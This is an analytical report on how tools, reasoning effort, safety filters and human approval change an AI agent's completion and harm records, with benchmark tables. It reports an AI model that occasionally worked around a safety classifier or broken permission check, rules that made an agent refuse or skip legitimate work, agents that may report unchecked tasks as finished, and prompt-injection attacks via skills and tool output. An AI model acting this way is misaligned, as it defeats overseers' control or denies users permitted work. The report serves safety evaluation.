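| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
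| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The smallest model lost more than half of its successes on both benchmarks. It kept calling tools that no longer existed, and 66% of its bash-only Terminal-Bench runs ended after such calls. A harness that returned a list of valid tools after these calls might have saved some of the runs. The largest Nemotron model did better with bash alone and cost 53% less on SWE-bench, partly because it combined several steps in one command.

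The effect of removing predefined tools depends on more than a model's strength. Mistral Medium 3.5 had the highest SWE-bench score with these tools, but lost 23.2 points without them. A third of its bash-only runs on SWE-bench ended before it had edited any file, compared with 1.2% of its runs with the tools. On Terminal-Bench, it already used bash for most of its actions when it had the tools, and it scored higher with bash alone, although that gain isn't significant.

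The prompts in this comparison also differed, and the predefined tools came with a rule that the agent must read a file before changing it and with automatic error checks after edits to Python files. Those checks may explain some of the benefit. Fan and colleagues ran each setting once, and the results are significant only for Nemotron-3 30B on both benchmarks and for Nemotron-3 550B and Mistral on SWE-bench.

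A small model doesn't always need specialized tools. In tests by Alier Forment and colleagues, a 27-billion-parameter model finished 19 of 20 command-line attempts in five of the seven harnesses, and its cheapest runs were in the two most minimal ones. The task used common Git commands, which appear often in training data.

Specialized tools may improve consistency more than the average score. Xu and colleagues gave their shell-only agent simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files, all of which the shell could already do. Average success rates stayed similar, but the chance of nine successes in nine attempts rose for all three models: from 2.0% to 9.4% for Qwen3Coder-30B, from 26.6% to 28.0% for Kimi K2.5, and from 25.2% to 28.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to fewer malformed commands and broken edits. The increase for Qwen3Coder-30B equals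 about five more tasks out of 65, and it held up when they ran three times as many attempts. When the agent could act only by writing Python code, it used far fewer tokens, and a team that looked only at pass rate and cost would have chosen that version, but Qwen3Coder-30B's chance of nine straight successes fell to 0.2%.

### Better tools and new powers

In all these comparisons of formats and shells, the agent could do roughly the same things before and after the change. Such a change affects its competence, meaning how well it does those things. A tool that sends money, by contrast, adds a power, meaning the agent can affect the world in a way it couldn't before.

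An agent's record from before a change can provide some evidence of its competence afterward, but it contains no observations of actions the agent couldn't yet take. Suppose an agent has answered 2,000 billing questions without a harmful action. By the 3/n rule, its harm rate on such questions is probably below 0.15%. The operator then lets it issue refunds. The agent has issued none before, so n is zero and the record sets no upper limit on the rate of harmful refunds. Adding a new power is therefore a strong reason to consider resetting the record.

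The agent's record from before it had the refund tool still helps with a rough forecast. If it looked up the wrong customer in 0.5% of the old questions and makes the same mistake at the same rate when issuing refunds, about five of its next 1,000 refunds will go to the wrong person. In the old system, that mistake only produced a wrong answer, which someone could question. Other failures, such as paying twice after a timeout, were impossible before the agent had the tool. The tool may also change how the agent handles familiar work, because it might now issue a refund in response to a complaint that it would previously have passed to a person.

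The number of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do. Replacing fifteen narrow database tools with a general shell shortens the list but may let the agent delete files or contact other systems. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) describes shell access as all-or-nothing, whereas an MCP server can set permissions for each tool and user. Vercel limited the risk by giving d0 read-only access to its data warehouse. Yang and colleagues found that one code-running tool preserves the pass rate, but they switched off approval prompts and sandboxing in their tests, so the result can't be used to judge the tool's effect on harm.

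What an agent can do also depends on its logins and network access. In the MCP runs by Alier Forment and colleagues, the agents still had a shell, but without a GitHub login they couldn't use it to change the online repository. Adding the login would have let them do so without any change to the tool descriptions. Connecting an agent to an outside MCP server can also give it powers the operator didn't intend, because the outside service publishes the tool list and can add to it later.

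## Reasoning effort as a setting

An operator can change how an agent works without changing its model or tools by adjusting its reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model thinks before it answers or acts. The setting is often a single word in a request, such as "medium" or "high", but it can affect how many files the agent reads, whether it runs the tests and when it stops.

### What an effort level controls

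Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the model receives the effort level as part of the request and has learned in training how to behave at each level. At a higher level, the model tends to read more files, check more of its work and get further through a task before returning to the user. At a lower level, it is more likely to ask for missing context than to look for it.

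Anthropic's *Effort* describes an effort level as a behavioral signal, not a fixed allowance of tokens. At low effort, the model still thinks about hard problems, but less than it would at a higher level. It also tends to make fewer and shorter tool calls.

A thinking budget is a separate control that caps the tokens a model may spend on thinking in one request, so it has an effect only if the model gets close to the cap. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 with budgets of 32,000 and 4,000 tokens. The model thought for a median of 420 tokens per turn under the larger budget and 387 under the smaller one, and the sessions were indistinguishable.

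### Who sets the level

A model's default effort level can depend on the harness. Claude Sonnet 5.5 defaults to high effort through Anthropic's API but to medium in Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.7 defaults to high through the API and to "xhigh", one level up, in Claude Code. Two records for the same model with default settings can therefore describe different behavior.

Other settings can override the default effort level. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, Claude Code checks an environment variable first, then a level picked during the session, a launch option and saved settings. An organization can cap the level. If a model doesn't support the chosen level, Claude Code uses the next lower level the model supports, so "xhigh" runs as "high" on Claude Opus 4.6. When a safety classifier moves a session from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, the session usually keeps its level, so Opus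 4.8 may run at medium instead of its default of high.

The server may also ignore the setting. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Code requested "xhigh" effort from the Qwen models, but the server software discarded the request. The models produced about as much reasoning per step as they did in OpenCode, which requested no effort level.

The level names also don't follow a common scale. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 2025 tests, "high" meant a thinking budget of 4,096 tokens for Claude models, while the robotics study called a budget of about that size "low". Anthropic calibrates its levels separately for each model. It reports that Opus 5.5 at medium matches or beats Opus 5 at high on its coding and knowledge-work tests, and that Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn at a given level.

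### Effort, retries and step limits

Raising reasoning effort can change an agent's chance of success on each attempt, whereas a retry only adds another attempt with the same chance. Kim and colleagues compared medium and high effort on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. With 128 attempts at each of 63 hard tasks, the model solved 52 (82.5%) at least once at medium effort and 58 (92.1%) at high effort, so high effort solved some tasks that repeated attempts at medium effort did not. Two improved harnesses at medium effort solved 56 and 58 tasks, which suggests that a better harness can sometimes make up for lower reasoning effort.

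Reasoning effort can affect how many steps an agent tries to take before it reaches its step limit. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that higher effort on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench produced more reasoning over about the same number of turns, while on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified it produced both more reasoning and more turns. Raising effort on coding work without raising the step limit could therefore cause more runs to end early.

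Output caps create a similar problem because thinking counts toward them. OpenAI warns that a model can reach its cap before writing any visible answer, and recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting. OpenCode's cut-off replies with Qwen3.8-27B show how this can be mistaken for weak performance. Evaluators who raise effort without raising the caps can wrongly conclude that more thinking makes the model perform worse.

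OpenAI also offers a "pro" mode, in which the model does more work per answer and which has its own effort levels. If a log records only "high", readers can't tell which mode the agent used.

### How pass rate, cost and time change

Some of the largest gains come from raising effort from a very low level. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested teams of agents that had to share information to defuse a simulated bomb. Teams using Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of 216 episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 at several effort levels. Higher effort raised one model's completion rate from 55% to 100% on the basic tasks and from 10% to 90% on a harder version. Variation between reruns can't plausibly explain changes this large.

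Gains are smaller near the top of the effort scale. In Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, an agent builds a program and then extends its own code as new requirements arrive. The benchmark has 196 checkpoints across 36 problems, and its leaderboard lists three current models at two effort levels each. Erosion is the share of the code's complexity that is in overly complex functions, so lower is better.

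| Model and harness | Effort | Checkpoints solved | Cost per checkpoint | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | medium | 29.6% | $0.99 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | xhigh | 27.6% | $4.17 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | medium | 29.1% | $1.33 | 0.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | xhigh | 31.6% | $3.87 | 0.56 |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | medium | 25.5% | $1.25 | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | xhigh | 28.1% | $2.64 | 0.75 |

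The number of solved checkpoints differs by four for Opus 5.5 and by five for each GPT-6 model. Even if no other checkpoint's outcome changed, McNemar's test would give p = 0.125 for Opus 5.5 and p = 0.06 for each GPT-6 model, so none of the differences is significant. The two GPT-6 Astra rows also come from different versions of Codex. The cost differences are much clearer. With Opus 5.5, a solved checkpoint cost about $3.35 at medium and $15.14 at xhigh.

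Erosion was lower at xhigh for all three models, and much lower for Opus 5.5. An operator who plans to maintain the code for years might pay for xhigh, even though the pass rates alone don't justify the extra cost.

The laboratories' advice is consistent with small gains from the highest effort settings. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 gets most of its capability gain at the "high" setting, and that "max" often adds little over "xhigh". OpenAI recommends "xhigh" only where a developer's own tests show a clear benefit.

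Lower effort doesn't always save money. In one comparison in *ScrambleToolBench*, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. These figures include the tokens used on failures, which were more common at low effort.

More reasoning effort generally takes longer because models generate tokens one at a time. Letting the model decide how much to think can limit the delay. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that a Gemini web agent completed 32.1% of tasks on its automatic setting, compared with 32.5% on the best fixed budget, and took less time.

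### Evidence against "more is better"

In the same web-browsing study, success rose from about 24% with a budget of 256 tokens to a peak of 32.5% with 8,192, then fell to about 26% with 16,384. Judging from these rates, the study appears to have used 165 tasks, so the fall is about 11 tasks. If two runs disagree on 14% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's harness comparisons, the smallest detectable difference is about 8 points. The fall is smaller than that, so it could be noise.

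The best-known counterexample comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where Kapoor and colleagues compared four 2025 models at two effort settings each, in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The Claude models ran with reasoning off or high, and OpenAI's o4-mini ran at low or high. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of the 36 combinations. According to the paper's abstract, higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the count of 21 includes ties.

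If effort made no difference and there were no ties, the lower setting would do better in 21 or more of 36 comparisons about one time in five, so the count doesn't show that thinking hurts. But it undermines the assumption that a higher setting reliably helps, at least for those models and the Claude models' modest 4,096-token budget. Some of the test sets were small, so individual reversals are weak evidence.

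Liu and Han tested a simpler change by turning thinking off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They ran each harness on their 45 hardest SWE-bench tasks, twice with thinking and twice without.

| Harness | Thinking on | Thinking off | Change in points | Median steps, on and off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 31.1% | 20.0% | −11.1 | 106.5 and 98 |
| Claude Code | 23.3% | 25.6% | +2.2 | 103.5 and 126 |
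| OpenCode | 14.8% | 18.2% | +3.4 | 56 and 78.5 |

The two gains are well within noise. They are one or two tasks per run, and an unchanged rerun on this set could move the total by up to three. The loss for mini-SWE-agent is about five tasks per run (p = 0.04), but correcting for the three tests raises p to about 0.12. This harness also scored highest of the three with thinking on, so luck in those runs may have exaggerated the drop.

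Liu and Han conclude that the value of thinking depends on the harness. This is plausible, since the agent took more steps in Claude Code and OpenCode when thinking was off, and those steps may have made up for the lost reasoning. But the conclusion needs a larger test. Even in Claude Code, HY4-Preview solved 18 tasks with thinking off, compared with 23 with it on, although one run per setting is too little to establish a loss (p = 0.27).

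An average can also hide changes in which tasks succeed. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks and found that higher effort often raised overall success but lost some tasks that lower effort had solved. Some of these losses are expected, because rerunning the same setup also loses some tasks. A task is good evidence that extra thinking did harm only if it passes repeatedly at the lower level and fails repeatedly at the higher one.

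### Mistakes, unchecked work and independent choices

Higher effort could reduce harm by making the agent check its work, or increase it by making the agent do more. The bomb-defusing experiment shows how both can happen. Allowing up to 4,096 tokens of thinking instead of none cut the number of episodes that ran out of time from 75 to 41, but the number that ended with a wrong action rose from 97 to 109.

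The agents were more accurate when they acted with capped thinking than with thinking off. Of the episodes that didn't time out, 62% ended in a wrong action, down from 69%. But more teams got as far as acting, so the total number of wrong actions rose. With uncapped thinking, only 87 episodes failed for any reason, so there must have been fewer wrong actions than in either of the other settings. A wrong move in a game is only a rough stand-in for harm, but an operator could see the same pattern if a little more thinking led an agent to issue refunds it would previously not have issued.

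In Anthropic's coding tests of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, a higher effort level led to more checks and more tested edge cases, but also to more choices the model made on its own. Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early in long agent prompts. An agent that skips a check may report a task as finished without confirming that it is.

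These descriptions cover tendencies, not how often harm occurs. To test whether a change in effort is safe, evaluators would need to count forbidden actions and false reports of completion at each effort level.

### If "high" changes its meaning

Suppose a provider changes a model so that "high" reasoning effort produces half as much thinking, but keeps the same model and level names. The operator's settings file stays the same, but the agent may read fewer files and run fewer checks, so the old reliability record applies to a different configuration.

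Anthropic disclosed that it recalibrated its effort levels between Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, and it advises developers to repeat their effort tests. The model name also changed, so the switch would be visible in a log. Some models change while their names stay the same. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice, and the API name for DeepSeek-V4-Flash now points to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A change to the default effort level, such as the one Anthropic made in Claude Code in March 2026, is easier to detect if the log records the level used.

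Token counts can reveal a change in reasoning effort much sooner than pass rates can. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code that left thinking off by default. The median output fell to about a quarter of its usual length, but the agent still solved 34 of 45 tasks, close to the 35 or 36 it solved in the current release.

The operator should make this comparison on a fixed set of tasks. Current models think longer about harder problems, so a change in users' requests would also change the average token count. Something may still have changed even if token counts stay steady, because a model can use the same number of tokens differently.

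Missing logs can make an effort comparison impossible to reconstruct. In parts of the robotics study, only the 26% of sessions that ran on a local machine had a recorded effort level. Among the sessions for Opus 5 labeled "xhigh", 13% had actually run at high, all on one day. To identify the configuration, an operator needs to log the following for each model call:

- the exact model that answered, the company hosting it and the harness version
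- the effort level requested and the level applied after defaults, caps and fallbacks, as far as the provider discloses it
- whether thinking was on, with any thinking budget, output cap or special mode such as "pro"
- the reasoning tokens, total output tokens and tool calls, and the reason the reply ended

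## Safety filters, completed tasks and harmful actions

A safety filter can switch models in the middle of a task, which is one reason it matters which model answered each call. A filter can also refuse a request, stop an action or edit a message. These interventions affect both how many tasks an agent completes and how often it does harm, and they often improve one while worsening the other.

### Where a filter sits and what it can do

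| Position | What the filter checks | What it might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's message and attached files | A request to write malware |
| Proposed action | A tool call, before the harness runs it | An email to someone the user never approved |
| Tool result | A web page, file or message that a tool returns | Instructions planted by a stranger |
| Output | The model's reply, during or after writing | Detailed help with a weapon |

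One system can cover several of these positions. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 check everything the model reads, including memory, search results and files. Content the user never typed can therefore trigger them.

A filter that flags something can refuse the request, redirect it to another model, remove part of a message, hold an action for a person's approval, or return a reason and ask the model to revise. On Opus 5.5, filters refuse attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, send requests for offensive cybersecurity work to the older Opus 4.8, and send requests in risky areas of biology to Opus 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the conversation then stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back.

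Depending on the harness, a safety classifier's block can end a task or move a single step to a weaker model. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that a blocked request made through Anthropic's API returns a refusal unless the request names a fallback model. Code for retries or for continuing after a tool call often builds its own requests and can omit that setting. In an agent with several subagents, only the one that hit the block changes models.

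### False blocks and misses

A filter can make two kinds of error:

| | Filter allows it | Filter blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate request or action | Correct | False block |
| Harmful request or action | Miss | Correct |

The false-block rate is the share of legitimate actions that the filter stops, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. When harmful actions are rare, most of the actions that even a fairly accurate filter stops can be legitimate. For example, if 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, a filter with a 1% false-block rate and a 10% miss rate stops 9 harmful actions and about 100 legitimate ones.

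Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the score at which blocking starts. Lowering that threshold reduces misses but adds false blocks. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a classical result from statistics to show that, for any given miss rate and fixed information about an action, there is a minimum false-block rate. Combining classifiers that read the same information can't lower this minimum, but adding information about the action can.

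A safety filter set to miss few malicious instructions can block most legitimate ones. Ray had 23 models rate 97 legitimate and 35 malicious instructions, then set thresholds to meet a target miss rate. With a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of malicious instructions and blocked 78% of legitimate ones. With a 5% target, all 23 models blocked everything. The small sample explains much of that last result. Each threshold was based on about 17 malicious examples, and even catching all 17 can't guarantee a miss rate below about 5%.

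### How small error rates add up over a long task

A filter may check an agent dozens of times during an hour of work, so false blocks compound just as invalid tool calls do. With a false-block rate f and n independent checks, a legitimate task avoids any false block with probability (1 − f)^n. Over 50 checks, 61% of legitimate tasks avoid a false block at a 1% rate, and 95% do at a 0.1% rate.

A safety filter's misses also compound over a task. If 1% of an agent's proposed actions are harmful and the filter misses 10% of those, at least one harmful action will get through in about 5% of 50-action tasks.

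Real checks aren't independent, however, because false blocks cluster by subject. Suppose 2% of tasks concern computer security, half of all checks on those tasks produce a false block, and checks on other tasks never do. The average false-block rate is still 1%, but almost every security task gets blocked. How often an operator runs into false blocks therefore depends far more on the kind of work than on the average rate.

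Test results for Claude Fable 5 show this clustering. Vals AI scored the model twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the overall Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

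Blocks also cluster within a conversation. The flagged content stays in the history, so resending the same request triggers the same block, as Bricken and colleagues warn. Retries help with random failures but not with these blocks. The weaker model may still finish a blocked task, so the share of unblocked tasks, which the formula gives, can be well below the share completed.

### Claude Fable 5's changing filters

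Anthropic revised the filters around Fable 5 several times in the summer of 2026. It had launched the model on June 9 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of trusted organizations. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Opus 4.8 answered instead. Opus 4.8 also took over when the classifiers flagged suspected distillation, the collecting of a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers strict and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

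Under another safeguard, Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models and would not tell the user, according to the launch documentation quoted in Willison (2026). The methods included altering prompts and slightly adjusting the weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. In those organizations' logs, the safeguard's effects would have looked like ordinary failures by Fable 5.

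Anthropic reversed this decision within two days and made such requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, includes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build. An invisible one could target requests more narrowly, with very few false blocks. The visible version may therefore block more legitimate work, but an operator can count the blocks.

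On June 12, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend both models for all users. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Access returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, the behavior in the report was routine defensive work that several weaker models could also do. If so, the change probably prevented little harm and mostly inconvenienced ordinary programmers.

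The next revision loosened the biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, describes how the company rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should catch, listed benign uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms or lab results now reach Fable 5, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a fallback model. The fallback model had changed to Opus 5, so requests that still triggered the filter were answered by a different model than in June.

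Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* reports that, according to Anthropic, cyber safeguards intervene 60% less often per Claude Code session, on average, than the previous Fable 5 safeguards did. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the same figure for "some users". It also mentions 85% fewer interventions in biology, which probably refers to the August change.

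Part of the 60% drop in interventions comes from a change in the rules rather than a more accurate classifier. Fable 5.1 permits searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's filters blocked, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new models. If the comparison is with the stricter July classifier, part of the drop also comes from reversing the earlier tightening. But the system card also reports fewer false blocks on purely defensive coding than with Fable 5. The classifiers still caught essentially all of the harmful examples in Anthropic's test, although a test with a near-perfect score can't detect a small rise in misses.

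### The same weights under two sets of filters

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and are described in the system card as two configurations of one model. The difference in their scores is therefore a fairly direct measure of how much the filters lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 succeeded on 60.9% of attempts and Fable 5.1 on 55.8%, both in Claude Code at maximum effort. Mythos 5.1 attempted each of the test's 66 tasks ten times, and Fable 5.1 attempted each fifteen times.

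The 5.1-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could be. The evidence for the previous pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, is weaker. Anthropic reports 45% for Mythos 5 and 42% for Fable 5, but the public leaderboard lists Fable 5 at 44.5%, which would reduce the gap to 0.5 points. The benchmark also includes computational biology and other scientific work, where filters trigger more often than in everyday programming.

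The effect is much larger in offensive cybersecurity. The classifiers flagged Fable 5.1's work so consistently that Anthropic treats its cyber performance as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. An operating record for "Fable 5.1" on this kind of work would therefore mostly describe Opus 4.8.

Redirecting blocked requests to another model can also change an agent's conduct, so a stricter filter can reduce one kind of harm and increase another. Anthropic audited Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in about 720 simulated investigations each. Fable 5.1 ran with every classifier, and other models could take over after a block. Mythos 5.1 ran without the cyber classifiers, and a block stopped it without handing the conversation to another model. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse on disallowed cyberoffense, but Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse on several other measures because the models that took over after a block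 were less well aligned.

### What guardrails cost in completed tasks

Few studies run the same agent with and without its guardrails and measure both completion and harm. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) does this for Fo, a personal assistant that sends email, makes bookings and spends money. The researchers work for Fo's developer, Wajo. They ran each task three times in a simulated world of businesses and people. Some tasks contained a trap, such as a private detail that could slip into a group email, and each trap had a matching control in which sharing or sending was the right action.

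| | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Errands completed | 218 of 311 | 220 of 309 |
| Trap runs with a violation | 20 of 173 | 10 of 172 |
| Clear harms, after human review | 5 of 173 | 0 of 172 |
| Controls passed | 400 of 429 | 394 of 432 |

Olieslagers and colleagues matched the results by task and found that completion changed by 0.5 points. The guardrails did little to change Fo's judgment. Fo still tried to send many of the same unrequested emails, but the guardrail held them and Fo asked the user first. The simulated user answered only slightly more questions on the trust tasks, 0.82 per run, up from 0.77.

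The evidence for less harm is suggestive but not firm. A split of 5 to 0 has a p-value of about 0.06, and zero harms in 172 runs still allows a true rate of up to about 1.7% in situations like these. In most of the messages that the privacy guardrail changed, it removed a detail that the user had asked to share, such as travel dates. The scoring missed this because no graded outcome changed, but the recipient sometimes lacked information they needed.

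A guardrail can reduce task completion further when the agent abandons work after it triggers. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) wrote 15 rules from records of past failures and gave the relevant ones to Claude Code, running with Claude Haiku 4.5, before it acted. The rules are instructions that can't block an action, so the result depends on whether the model follows them. Each of the 100 test tasks combined ordinary work with one step designed to provoke bad behavior, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without them.

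With rules, the share of runs with abnormal behavior fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. But in 19.3% of those runs, the agent refused or skipped legitimate work that it could safely have done, which never happened without rules. It finished all the legitimate work in 42% of runs, down from 49%, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. Fully successful runs, in which the agent handled the bad step well and did everything else, rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

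Three reviewers also judged the effect of the rules on each of the 300 runs and counted 129 safety gains, 32 adverse effects and 139 runs with no effect. In total, 55 runs lost some legitimate work, including 29 counted as safety gains, so 32 is too low a count of the runs in which the rules did harm. The reviewers could tell which runs had the rules, and some of the 129 gains may come from random variation between reruns. The balance of gains and harms would also be different in everyday use, where most tasks contain no trap and the rules have less to prevent.

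The same guardrail can affect agents very differently. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a permission system for skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. Each skill lists the permissions it needs, and the system blocks tool calls that go beyond the list. Pan and colleagues ran three agents on 50 skills from SkillInject, an existing public benchmark that pairs safe skills with versions containing malicious instructions. The table covers the versions in which those instructions are disguised as a normal part of the job.

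| Agent and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with SkillGuard | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 and 27 of 50 | 39 and 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 and 3 of 50 | 40 and 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 and 1 of 50 | 29 and 29 of 41 |

Overall completion fell by 6.5 points, from 87.1% to 80.6%, and Codex accounts for the whole loss. Only one of its 41 tasks failed without SkillGuard, so at most one task can have changed from failure to success. McNemar's test gives a p-value between 0.008 and about 0.02, depending on whether that task succeeded with SkillGuard. Testing three agents makes one such result somewhat less surprising, but the loss is probably real. Codex also had the largest proportional fall in successful attacks, so SkillGuard may have intervened more often with Codex.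 Each agent ran a different model, so it is impossible to tell whether the harness or the model caused the difference.

SkillGuard contributed little to Claude Code's low attack rate. Pan and colleagues attribute the low rate partly to refusals and partly to the agent's failure to finish complex jobs, including their malicious steps. An agent can have a low harm rate because it isn't very capable, and that rate may rise after an upgrade.

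### Why a filter that is good on text can be poor on tool calls

Developers often test classifiers on written requests, which can largely be judged by their wording. But whether a tool call is acceptable often depends on who asked for it. "Send the report to this address" is fine if the user wrote it, but may be theft if it came from a web page the agent opened.

Ray tested safety filters on 123 pairs of tool calls. The two cases in each pair had identically worded calls and instructions, but the instruction came from the user in one and from untrusted tool output in the other, so a filter that reads only the call can't do better than chance, or 50%. When Ray also gave three small models the context, the one with 0.5 billion parameters stayed at 50%, the one with 3 billion reached 56.1%, and the one with 7 billion reached 96.7%. A good filter therefore needs both the right context and a model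 that can use it.

Other rules depend on earlier actions. For example, several transfers can each be harmless but together exceed a daily limit on payments to any one recipient. A filter that scores one call at a time can't enforce such a limit, but a simple program that keeps a running total can, without a language model.

Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. After a block, one agent may stop while another proposes a different harmful action. Ray proves that two such agents can behave identically without a filter and have filters with identical error rates, yet differ in how safely they can operate with a filter. Evaluators therefore have to run the agent and filter together, because they can't determine how the combination will behave from the unfiltered agent's logs and the filter's test scores.

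Ray did so with a 7-billion-parameter agent in 949 simulated episodes per setting.

| Setting | Tool calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter filter | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter filter | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

The smaller model was the safer filter only because it blocked most calls. Successful attacks fell with the larger model, but not by a statistically significant amount. In a separate comparison of 389 matched episodes, 22 attacks succeeded only with the larger model as the filter and 29 only without it. Ray takes the 22 as evidence that blocking calls can lead to new attacks, but some of them may be due to random variation between runs.

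A milder version of the same problem occurs in real products. In Anthropic's internal use, Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check to finish a user's task. Anthropic found this and similar behavior in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

### What a looser or stricter filter does to the record

Loosening a safety filter tends to raise an agent's completion rate, because the agent can now finish tasks that the filter used to block. The old completion rate is then a conservative estimate of the new one. The old harm rate becomes much less useful, as it does when an agent gains a new capability, because the log has no outcomes for the actions that were blocked.

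Suppose an agent has handled 2,000 tasks without harm, under a filter that stopped 3% of them. By the 3/n rule, its harm rate is probably below 0.15%. A revised filter then lets through half of the tasks the old one stopped, which is 1.5% of the total. If all of these ended in harm, the harm rate could reach about 1.65%, eleven times the old limit. The true rate is probably far lower, because most of the blocked tasks were likely harmless, but the record can't show how much lower.

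Tightening a filter can make the old completion rate too optimistic. If the new filter blocks everything the old one did and a further 2% of tasks, the completion rate can fall by up to 2 points. The old harm record remains more reliable than the old completion rate, because every action the new filter allows was also possible under the old one. This reasoning fails if a block sends the task to a less reliable model or stops the agent halfway through, for example after charging a customer but before placing the order. It also fails if retraining a classifier makes it stricter on some requests and looser on others, which the overall block rate would not show.

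These differences suggest keeping separate records for completion and harm. A team that ran a coding agent on Fable 5 in June could reasonably have kept its harm record after the July redeployment, but it needed to measure its completion rate again. The August revision would hardly have mattered to that team, but it would have let a medical company use Fable 5 for work on which the model had almost no record. The September release changed the weights and loosened the cyber filters together, so the team couldn't have used a before-and-after comparison to determine which of the two had changed its results.

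## Human approval as part of the system that was measured

A person who approves an agent's actions is also a filter, and one whose error rates can change during a single afternoon. If an agent has a good record from behind an approval gate, its operator may want to remove the gate. The record gives weaker support for that than it seems to, for these reasons:

1. People could stop the agent's actions throughout the period that the record covers.
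2. They did stop some actions that would have caused harm.
3. The recorded harm rate counts only harm that happened.

The recorded harm rate therefore describes the agent and its reviewers together, and doesn't directly describe the agent alone.

Suppose the agent proposes a harmful action in a share a of its tasks, and reviewers catch a share c of those proposals. The recorded harm rate is then

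h = a(1 − c).

If an agent proposes harmful actions in 2% of tasks and human reviewers catch 90% of them, the recorded harm rate is 0.2%. Removing the approval gate raises it tenfold, to 2%. If the gate stays but tired reviewers catch only 50%, harm rises to 1% with no change to the agent. The proposal rate and the catch rate can't be worked out from the recorded harm rate alone. An agent that proposes harmful actions in 0.4% of tasks, with reviewers who catch half of them, would also show 0.2%, but removing its gate would only double the harm.

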